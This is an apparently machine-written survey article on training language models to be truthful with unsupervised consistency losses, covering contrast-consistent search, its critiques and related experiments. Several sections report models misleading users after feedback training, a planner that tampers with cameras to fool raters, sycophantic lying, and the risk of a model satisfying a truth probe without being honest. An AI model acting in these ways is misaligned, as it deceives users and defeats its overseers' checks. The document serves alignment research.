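# Training Language Models to Be Truthful with Unsupervised Consistency Losses

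## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An unsupervised consistency loss penalizes a language model during training when its answers, or the internal states behind them, are inconsistent with each other. The loss is unsupervised because nobody labels which answers are true. For example, if a model gives both a statement and its negation a 90% chance of being true, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, and a training procedure can detect the inconsistency without labels showing which one. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, hope that these losses could make models more truthful, even on questions that no human can check.

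### How training can reward falsehood

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at some task. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the task is to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Developers then finetune the model, which means training it further, but much more briefly, towards particular behaviour. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from human ratings, or from a second model that predicts human ratings,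 this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Imitating human text and pleasing human raters are both different from telling the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and that a model that learns to please raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example of the first problem. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a crude model answers that the mirror is broken. A more advanced model, which may well be better at predicting human text, answers that you get seven years of bad luck.

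*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where raters cannot detect errors. One model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner picks the actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may in some sense "know" about the tampering while the pictures it outputs show happy people, and anyone who judges by those pictures will reward the wrong plan.

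These cases show the difference between truthfulness and honesty, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and reports it is honest but untruthful. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for, which avoids having to settle what a model believes. By that definition, a rating process that favours pleasant falsehoods produces lies regardless of what the network represents internally.

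A consistency loss compares a model only with itself, so it targets honesty more directly than truthfulness. It can make the model truthful only to the extent that the model's internal picture of the world is accurate. It doesn't guarantee honesty either, since a model could lie consistently.

### Evidence that feedback loosens claims from facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far training on ratings can move a model's claims away from the information it has. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. In the experiment, an AI assistant helps a shopper who wants a particular feature choose among three products. The shopper can see only the prices. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of what the assistant privately knew: the product had the feature,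 the product lacked it, or there was no information either way. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. Another language model then sorted each reply by whether it claimed that the feature was present, absent or uncertain. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies in each category changed as follows:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed "present", before → after | Claimed "uncertain", before → after | Claimed "absent", before → after |
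|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues quantified the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. For a three-by-three table of n cases, V equals √(χ²/2n), where χ² measures how far the table departs from what would be expected by chance. V is 0 when the assistant's information does not help predict its claim, and 1 when the information fully determines the claim. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, a drop of 0.306 (95% confidence interval 0.278 to 0.334).

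A fall like that could mean that feedback training had confused the model about the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model the question separately in multiple-choice form and took the probability on the first token of its answer as its belief, p. They then computed a "Bullshit Index", 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and the claim the assistant made. The index is near 0 when claims track beliefs, even in reverse as a systematic liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, and they conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

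The researchers got that "belief" by asking the model in another format, so it is also an output and not a measurement of the network's internals. The experiment shows that the model's multiple-choice answer differed from its sales talk, and a training procedure could detect that gap without knowing anything about the product. Much of the effect's size probably comes from the setting, where a pleasing falsehood is rewarded immediately. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, RLHF raised the frequency of four kinds of misleading language by between 7.9% and 9.9%, compared with 26.8% to 57.8% in the shopping test.

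### Adding a second term to the loss

The proposal is to leave the ordinary training task in place and add to it:

total loss = main loss + λ × consistency loss

The main loss is whatever the developer would have used anyway, such as the error in predicting the next token. The consistency loss is an auxiliary loss, a second term multiplied by a weight, λ (lambda), and added to the main loss. Computing it requires at least two related inputs, because a single answer can't be inconsistent on its own. λ determines how much a decrease in the consistency loss counts against an increase in the main loss. For example, if a change to the model's parameters would raise the main loss by 0.02 and lower the consistency loss by 0.1, the total falls, and training favours the change, only if λ is above 0.2.

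Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this template covers a wide range of existing methods, from training against flattery to training for logical coherence. Standard objectives score each answer separately, so a model can look fine on every question and still contradict itself across them. To address this, they define a function φ over a group of inputs and the model's answers. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are related as the inputs require and −1 if they are not. They maximise the main objective + λ × expected φ, which is the formula above with the signs reversed. In one of their examples, a model learns that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It should then mark as false the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, because the two statements contradict each other. The first statement is untrue, as Japan has had several emperors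 since, but the example still works because φ tests only whether contradictory statements get contradictory verdicts.

The consistency term is not enough on its own, because a model can achieve a low consistency loss without becoming more truthful. A model that answers "yes" to everything gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Similarly, a model can make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 by giving every statement 50%, or by labeling every true statement false and every false statement true. Machine-learning researchers call these trivial or degenerate solutions. Pres and colleagues keep the main loss to prevent them. A model that says "yes" to everything predicts text very badly, so its main loss would be high.

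This protection has limits. The main loss blocks a shortcut only when the shortcut raises the main loss by more than it lowers the consistency term, so a large λ weakens the barrier. The main loss also comes from human text or human ratings, which have the flaws already described. It penalises gibberish heavily, but it may not penalise at all a coherent account of the world that matches what most people believe, and such an account can also satisfy every consistency rule.

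A developer could instead impose consistency as a hard constraint. Training then looks for the lowest main loss among only those settings of the weights that satisfy the relation exactly, and λ is no longer needed. The version with λ is a soft penalty, which lets the model violate the relation but raises the total loss when it does. A hard constraint enforces the rule even where the rule is wrong. Many pairs of sentences in ordinary language look contradictory but aren't, and a hard constraint would force the model to treat one sentence in each pair as false. Under a soft penalty, strong evidence in the main loss can outweigh a bad rule. Pres and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, posterior regularisation, which finds the nearest set of answer probabilities that satisfies the relation and pulls the model towards it.

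### A model as its own judge

An early and very simple version of the idea appeared on the forum LessWrong. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) proposed asking a pretrained model questions, asking a second copy whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to give answers that the second more often judged truthful. The scheme needs a supply of questions but no labels, and it enforces agreement between a model's answers and the same model's judgments of them.

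He had low expectations, thinking the model would probably learn to adapt the style of its answers so that it would rate them as more truthful, and he was unsure how much real improvement would come with this. He also wondered whether any gain would appear on questions outside the training set. He suggested comparing training on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answering, with training on unrelated questions to see how much each improved the TruthfulQA score. Another difficulty is that the judge is a copy of the model it judges and has the same misconceptions, so a superstition they share passes every time.

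One commenter on the post noted that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, since one could finetune the model on the answers the judge accepted. Another asked how much a model would differ from an ordinary one if the constraint applied from the start of training. The reply was that a small pool of questions would probably lead to overfitting, where the model learns those particular questions and little else, while a very large pool might do something interesting. A third commenter had heard of similar experiments that helped, many of them unpublished.

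ryan_greenblatt also sketched variants that give the judge some advantage over the model. The judge might read relevant passages from Wikipedia first. Or the developer might put one question to the model under two prompts, one full of conspiracy theories and one full of careful answers, and train it to answer under the first as it does under the second. Both variants bring in some outside help, from the encyclopedia or from whoever chose the careful prompt, and this makes them a little less unsupervised than the original.

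### The case for doing without labels

Collin Burns, the first author of *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, gave the fullest argument for label-free methods in 2022. In Burns's view, human feedback works because people can still assess most of what models say. Once a model makes claims that nobody can assess, its developers must either restrict it to claims that people can check, which loses much of its value, or let raters reward claims whose truth they cannot judge. A method that never used human judgement avoids this problem. Today's experiments with such a method are also more informative, because it treats questions that people can and cannot answer in the same way, so success on the first kind is some evidence about the second.

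Burns gave three reasons why it should be possible to find a representation of truth inside a model. First, keeping track of whether a passage is true helps a model predict what comes next, so training should lead it to represent truth somewhere in its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. Second, neural networks often represent useful properties in a simple form, such as a single direction among those numbers. Third, truth obeys logical rules that few other properties obey, so one can search for a property that follows those rules.

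In a 2023 post on finding concepts inside models by the relations those concepts satisfy, Kaarel Hänni put this last point in philosophical terms. The search relies on the coherence theory of truth, under which true beliefs are those that fit together. Adding even one labelled example, such as "2+2=4", would make it rely partly on the rival correspondence theory, under which beliefs are true when they match the world.

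Burns expected a model to represent other properties that could be as coherent as truth. For example, a model trained on human text will also represent what a human would say. He guessed that there would be few such properties, so perhaps one to three bits of further information would identify the right one. Those bits might not require labels, because on a question no human can answer, the "what a human would say" property should give a probability near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident one way or the other. All of this assumes that the model represents the truth about such questions, and one of Burns's more serious worries was that it might not.

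Paul Christiano, who wrote the camera example with two others, agreed with much of this but thought it put the emphasis in the wrong place. He replied that unsupervised methods work mostly when the model represents truth simply enough. But in that case a supervised method that prefers simple solutions should work too, because "answer honestly" would be simpler than nearly any way of cheating. On this view, how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether the method uses labels. Christiano would use whatever labels were available, since they can only help, and test whether a method works without them mainly as a check for overfitting, which he would suspect if the method needed labels to perform well. He also doubted that the line between human-level and superhuman questions disappears so easily for language models, whose pretraining text is itself at human level.

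Burns answered that simplicity is only one property to search for, and that enough properties together might single out the truth. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is the simpler strategy, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave similar odds, 75 to 80%, to his own version of the hypothesis, though most of that probability depended on allowing that developers might first have to adjust how they prompt or train the model.

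Christiano's point also applies to training, which lowers a consistency loss through whatever change to the weights is easiest to find. If the model already has a simple representation of truth, the easiest change may be to report it. Otherwise, it may be easier to report a better-organised set of popular beliefs.

### Training against the measure

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method Burns and his colleagues developed, fits a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, without changing the model itself. Adding a consistency measure to the model's training objective is riskier, as another participant in the discussion with Burns and Christiano explained. A method that depends on incidental properties of neural networks, such as truth happening to lie along a simple direction, is probably not robust enough to optimise against. Training can change the weights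 so that the model still scores well on the measure but the property no longer tracks truth. The participant considered training directly against the measure an important danger, and a greater one than a model deliberately manipulating its own internal states. The measure would still be useful for testing other techniques, as long as nobody optimises against it too hard.

Burns conceded that the method as it stood would not hold up under such optimisation. He defended it as a natural part of the larger problem and an easier one to work on, and thought it might yield a system that answers questions reliably even without any optimisation. Hänni wrote in a footnote that training against such a tool is possible but "seems dangerous for the usual reasons", though perhaps fine for someone clever about it. None of them had an experiment to settle the matter, and the danger may depend a good deal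 on how the loss enters training.

Researchers who have since tried consistency losses have differed in what they require to be consistent. The relation may hold between a statement and its negation, between premises and a conclusion, or between answers to one question under different framings. It may apply to the model's outputs or to its activations, where there are more ways to satisfy a rule without changing what the model says. Researchers have also applied the loss at different stages. In pretraining, it can influence how the model comes to represent the world, while in finetuning or reinforcement learning it acts on representations that mostly exist already. Some have trained all the weights, and others only a small added set or the final layer, which turns the last activations into scores for the next token. Training fewer weights limits how much the loss can distort or improve the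 model's representation of truth.

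## Contrast-consistent search: the loss and what satisfies it

The CCS loss is short enough to work through by hand. Burns and colleagues used it only to fit a probe, but it is an obvious candidate for training the model itself. Other researchers have analyzed it in enough detail to show what it can and can't single out.

### How the method works

CCS starts from unlabeled yes-no questions. A program writes out each question once with each answer to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). One text is true and the other false, but the method has no information about which. The answers can be any two opposites, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

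The language model then processes both texts, and the program records its activations at the last token. The two recordings differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so Burns and colleagues try to remove the difference in the final word. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then do the same separately for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, the two sets no longer form separate clusters.

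The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues treat this number, p(x), as the probability that text x is true. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and its constant, and it tries to make the following quantity small on average over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

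The left-hand part is the consistency term. It is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand part is the confidence term, which is 0 when the probe entirely rules out at least one of the two texts. Suppose the right answer to a question is "Yes". Different probes would score as follows:

| What the probe does | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
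| Favours the right answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Stays undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is certain of the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach a loss of 0 by assigning probability 0.5 to every answer if there were no confidence term, or by assigning 0 to every answer if there were no consistency term. Even with both terms, a probe that assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and 0 to the right one on every question has a loss of 0, which is lower than the loss of a probe that favours the right answers with less than full confidence.

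CCS answers a question by averaging p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The cautious probe in the table gives 0.85. The loss stays the same if p(x+) and p(x−) are swapped, so CCS can sort statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues handled this in their tests by scoring each probe both ways and keeping the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the labels and means no probe can score below 50%.

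An appendix describes how the sign could in principle be fixed without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the compound statement "A and B" must be false. The group that contains these compound statements is therefore the false one. This works only if the language model handles "and" reliably.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all released between 2019 and 2021 and small by today's standards, on ten datasets covering reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made each answer come up half the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS did nearly 13 points better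 than asking directly for T5, but 2 points worse for RoBERTa. They also balanced the datasets so that each answer was right half the time, which requires labels.

Burns and colleagues then tried to separate a model's output from what it represents internally by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For UnifiedQA, a model finetuned to answer questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Two other results weaken this evidence. Starting with correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was an unfamiliar kind of input. CCS also held up only when it used activations from the encoder, the half of the model that processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about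 as much as that of the model's own answers.

### Why any yes-no property satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. The hope for CCS had been that few features other than truth would allow this. For an example of an irrelevant property, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by answering "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters.

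A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that for any probe and any other set of answers to the questions, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The new probe replaces each of the two probabilities, p, with 1 − p on every question where the original probe disagrees with those answers.

This theorem requires a small change to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, but replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives (0.1, 0.8), which has a loss of 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues also include 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) in the minimum, so both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

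The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A probe this simple can use only what the activations already contain in a nearly linear form, and there is no obvious reason for a language model to represent whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and say that the probe training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm, and that nobody has a good argument that these favour truth. They went on to test what happens in practice.

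### What the probes found instead

Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and their main task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one experiment, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard clustering methods then did no better than chance on the reviews. Of 50 CCS runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights, a substantial number sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

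Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. To sort the questions by that word, the probe has to use some combination of the word and the answer, and Chinchilla's activations evidently contained one.

A more realistic experiment added a person's opinion to the prompt. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated, at random, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the reviews. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so that information was present. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model finetuned to follow instructions, a single mention of Alice's view did not have this effect, but repeating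 it several times did.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe might track what Alice believes, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. The prompt's statement that everyone copies Alice also makes the result somewhat more likely, since text that agrees with her is then the natural continuation.

In a third experiment, the opinion was less explicit and the task was to name the topic of a text. Worked examples at the start of the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on companies and did well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly kept giving the right answer. Even ordinary changes of wording affected the probes. On TruthfulQA, telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths raised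 their accuracy, which shouldn't happen if they were reading off knowledge.

In all of these experiments, the probe picks up whatever stands out most. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Newer label-free methods still have this problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested several, and none performed reliably on all three of its challenges.

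### Where the accuracy comes from

If the loss doesn't favour truth, something else must explain why CCS often finds it. Scott Emmons, whose 2023 analysis Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued that the contrast pairs do. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other cancels nearly everything except what depends on the answer. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most, can then find the direction that separates true answers from false ones. When Burns and colleagues tried PCA on the differences, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS.

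The comparison is less damning for consistency than it seems, because PCA on differences contains a version of the same idea. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, showed this with a textbook identity. If A is the score of the "Yes" text and B the score of the "No" text, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

PCA finds the direction that maximizes the left-hand side. This favours scores that spread widely, which resembles confidence, and scores that move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency across negation. So Farquhar and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely. They also find that PCA and CCS agree on more answers than their accuracies would predict, as one would expect if the two methods optimize for similar things.

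Other reformulations also suggest that the particular formula matters little once the contrast pairs are in place. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, built a different loss that, at one setting, gives a probe with very similar weights to the CCS probe. Schouten and Bloem (2025) argue that relative contrast consistency is what matters, and turn CCS into a matrix problem with an exact solution that performs about as well as the original.

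Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, asked how special the CCS probe is. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels scored at least 90%. In CCS's favour, a single probe fitted to all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so the method finds something the datasets share. But probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because any probe scoring below 50% has its predictions flipped. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

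Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time making the new probe's direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their information. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

He also checked the loss on questions outside the training set. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, and some CCS probes had a higher loss than that. They often judged both texts in a pair true, or both false, with great confidence. Their answers were still mostly right, because averaging the two judgments gives the right answer when the probe is more confident about the text it judges correctly. So a probe can be accurate without being consistent, which casts some doubt on the idea that consistency makes it accurate.

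The layer also mattered when Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer. CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer but held up better eight layers earlier. He tentatively suggests that the final activations keep mainly what helps to predict the next token, and that the truth of the preceding statement may no longer help after such a remark.

### Attempts to narrow the search

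Burns had hoped that one to three more bits of information would be enough to distinguish truth from the other candidate features. Roger's 20 directions make that less likely. Combinations of them often work too, so Roger estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits. Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than whether they classify statements differently. If all 20 give nearly the same answers, they are equivalent for his purposes.

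Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has only a few truth-like features. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions. These sets of beliefs are each fairly coherent, so further consistency rules might not exclude them. In a post accompanying their paper, they estimate an over 95% chance that CCS will not be directly useful for alignment, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general will not be.

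One response is to replace the confidence term with more consistency constraints, as Hänni, Laurito and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*. The confidence term penalizes probes even when uncertainty is correct. The right probability for "My next coin toss will land heads" is 0.5, but a probe that gives it incurs a loss of 0.25, the highest possible for a consistent pair. The proposed constraints use the laws of probability to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. For any two statements P and Q, exactly one of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "neither" is true, so the four probabilities must add up to 1, whereas that probe makes them add up to 2.

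A stricter version requires the probability of P to equal that of "P and Q" plus that of "P and not Q". Hänni and colleagues also suggested penalizing different probabilities for different phrasings of the same question. They mentioned Bayes' rule, which governs how probabilities should change with evidence, as another possible constraint. Burns liked the idea of replacing the confidence term and came to think it had a reasonable chance of working, but he worried that the open models of the time might handle "and" and "or" too poorly.

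These constraints would exclude many impostors, such as letter-counting, since the number of letters in "P and Q" has nothing to do with whether P and Q both hold. But two kinds of impostor would still satisfy them. A probe that recognises grammatical form can satisfy the sums exactly by giving 0.5 to every simple statement and 0.25 to every combination of two, unless normalisation removes the information about form. Any assignment of true and false to logically unrelated statements also obeys the laws of probability, provided that their combinations get the truth values that follow from it. For 100 such statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, of which one is correct. Some later work has built training losses from logical rules of this sort ("Losses built from logical rules").

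EleutherAI tested an expanded set of requirements. Its method, VINC-S, scores every direction in activation space on four counts, which give the method its name:

- variance, meaning that scores should spread widely across different statements;
- invariance, meaning that paraphrases of one statement should get nearly the same score;
- negative covariance, meaning that a statement and its negation should get opposite scores;
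- supervision, meaning that the average true statement and the average false one should lie far apart, where some labels are available.

Without the last requirement, the method is called VINC and needs labels only to settle the sign of the direction. The researchers turn each requirement into a matrix and add the four matrices together with adjustable weights. The best direction is the top eigenvector of the sum. A standard algorithm finds it exactly, so unlike CCS, the method gives the same result on every run. They note that the matrices can be updated with little computation as activations change, which would make the method practical while training a network, though they did not use it that way.

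The researchers tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of 12 tasks with models finetuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer correctly when it mentions "Alice". They trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached 0.648 with one of two ways of writing the paraphrases, compared with 0.63 for a simple supervised method that draws a line between the average true and average false statement, and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs.

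The best versions all used variance and gave the negation term no weight. Over all layers, negation consistency made the probes worse, and paraphrase invariance helped slightly if at all. The researchers call the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. They caution that the test may not have been fair, because they read the activations at a position where the finetuned models had not learned to make their errors. Still, negation consistency is the central requirement of CCS, and it did not help on a benchmark designed for the situation that motivates this research.

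### Whether there is one truth feature to find

A better loss would help only if models have a general representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for one with labelled data, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. They added two unusual kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt has the model play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie.

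Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary types worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance. Reversing its predictions would give 0.72, so the probe is still informative. The "lies" in its training data were true statements, so it could not follow both truth and honesty. It probably tracked literal truth in part, but with the labels reversed.

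A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one domain often misses it. Ying and colleagues found several orthogonal general directions, and after removing them still found directions that worked in only one domain. They conclude that truth features lie on a spectrum from general to specific. This fits Roger's 20 directions, but it is a problem for label-free methods because Ying and colleagues needed labels from every domain to find the general direction. Training with a consistency loss on one kind of question could find a domain-specific direction and still look successful.

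Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the finetuning that turns them into chat assistants, and found that finetuning moved sycophantic lying further from ordinary falsehood. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the ordinary types other than ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before finetuning and 0.62 after. They also shifted a smaller Llama's activations along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions made the right answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it slightly less likely. The effects were small, but they suggest that a direction can detect falsehood well without having much influence on how the model chooses its answers.

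### When the loss can also change the model

CCS keeps the language model's activations fixed and trains only a small probe, with 4,097 parameters for GPT-J, so the probe can find only what the model already represents in a nearly linear form. Roger's probes still overfitted. If the same loss could also adjust GPT-J's six billion weights, the probe would mostly no longer be limited to what the model already represents. The letter-counting probe, only a theoretical possibility while the model is fixed, would become reachable in principle, because training could build the activations it needs. More likely, training would strengthen something the model already represents, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt or what most people believe, until it satisfied the loss better than truth does.

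Training on the model's own answers would also let the model minimise the loss by answering "Yes" to every question, unless the developer adds a safeguard. A model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 would get the lowest possible loss. CCS prevents this in its probe because normalisation subtracts the averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts separately.

Using a loss on activations also risks training against the measure, as does using the probe's output as a reward ("Using a truth probe as the training reward"). But training could make a faint or scattered representation of truth clearer, which a probe on a fixed model cannot do.

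## Adding a consistency loss during pretraining

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, with an added consistency loss. The loss penalized the model for giving different answers to paraphrases of the same question. The experiment closely matches the proposal, though it is old and BERT is tiny by today's standards.

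### Training BERT to answer paraphrases alike

Elazar and colleagues first built a benchmark, ParaRel, with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. The patterns for each relation are paraphrases, so "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should get the same television network. Consistency is the share of pattern pairs for which the model gives the same top answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, using one standard pattern per relation. The models only had to choose from a list of plausible answers. The larger version of BERT was the most consistent, with matching answers on 61.1% of pairs.

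The obvious loss would check whether the top answers match. But a top answer changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the researchers compared the probabilities of all the candidate answers. If two paraphrases give the distributions P and Q, the penalty is

D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]

and the sum runs over the candidate answers a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. Suppose one wording gives NBC 80% and ABC 20%, while another gives them 40% and 60%. The penalty is then about 0.72, using natural logarithms. If both wordings gave NBC 80%, it would be 0, whichever network was right.

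The consistency loss sums this penalty over every pair of paraphrases. The total loss is λ times that sum plus BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words. Computing the second term on ParaRel patterns worked better than computing it on Wikipedia text. The patterns presumably had the right answers filled in from a database of facts, in which case BERT was also trained on true statements and the method was not entirely label-free.

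The researchers trained on three relations: a work's original language, what a thing is named after, and a programme's original network. They used three more to choose settings and tested on the remaining 25, with these results for the smaller version of BERT:

| Continued training | Consistency | Accuracy | Right on every paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both terms | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
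| Word prediction only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| (Always giving the commonest answer) | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8 points on relations outside its training. Training on word prediction alone raised them by 2.7 and 1.3 points, so the consistency loss accounts for about 3.1 points of consistency and only half a point of accuracy. The significance test compared the full method with the original BERT, not with the word-prediction run, so the half-point gain in accuracy may well be noise.

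With the consistency loss alone, BERT became much more consistent but less accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The word-prediction term prevented this collapse. The full method did not help on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, even when the questions were paraphrases.

Later researchers used the measurement more than the training method. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports considerably lower consistency in other languages than in English. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses a revised ParaRel to study how model size and looking up documents affect consistency. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) replaces the loss with finetuning. GPT-4 wrote consistent answers to paraphrased questions, and two smaller Llama chat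 models learned to imitate them.

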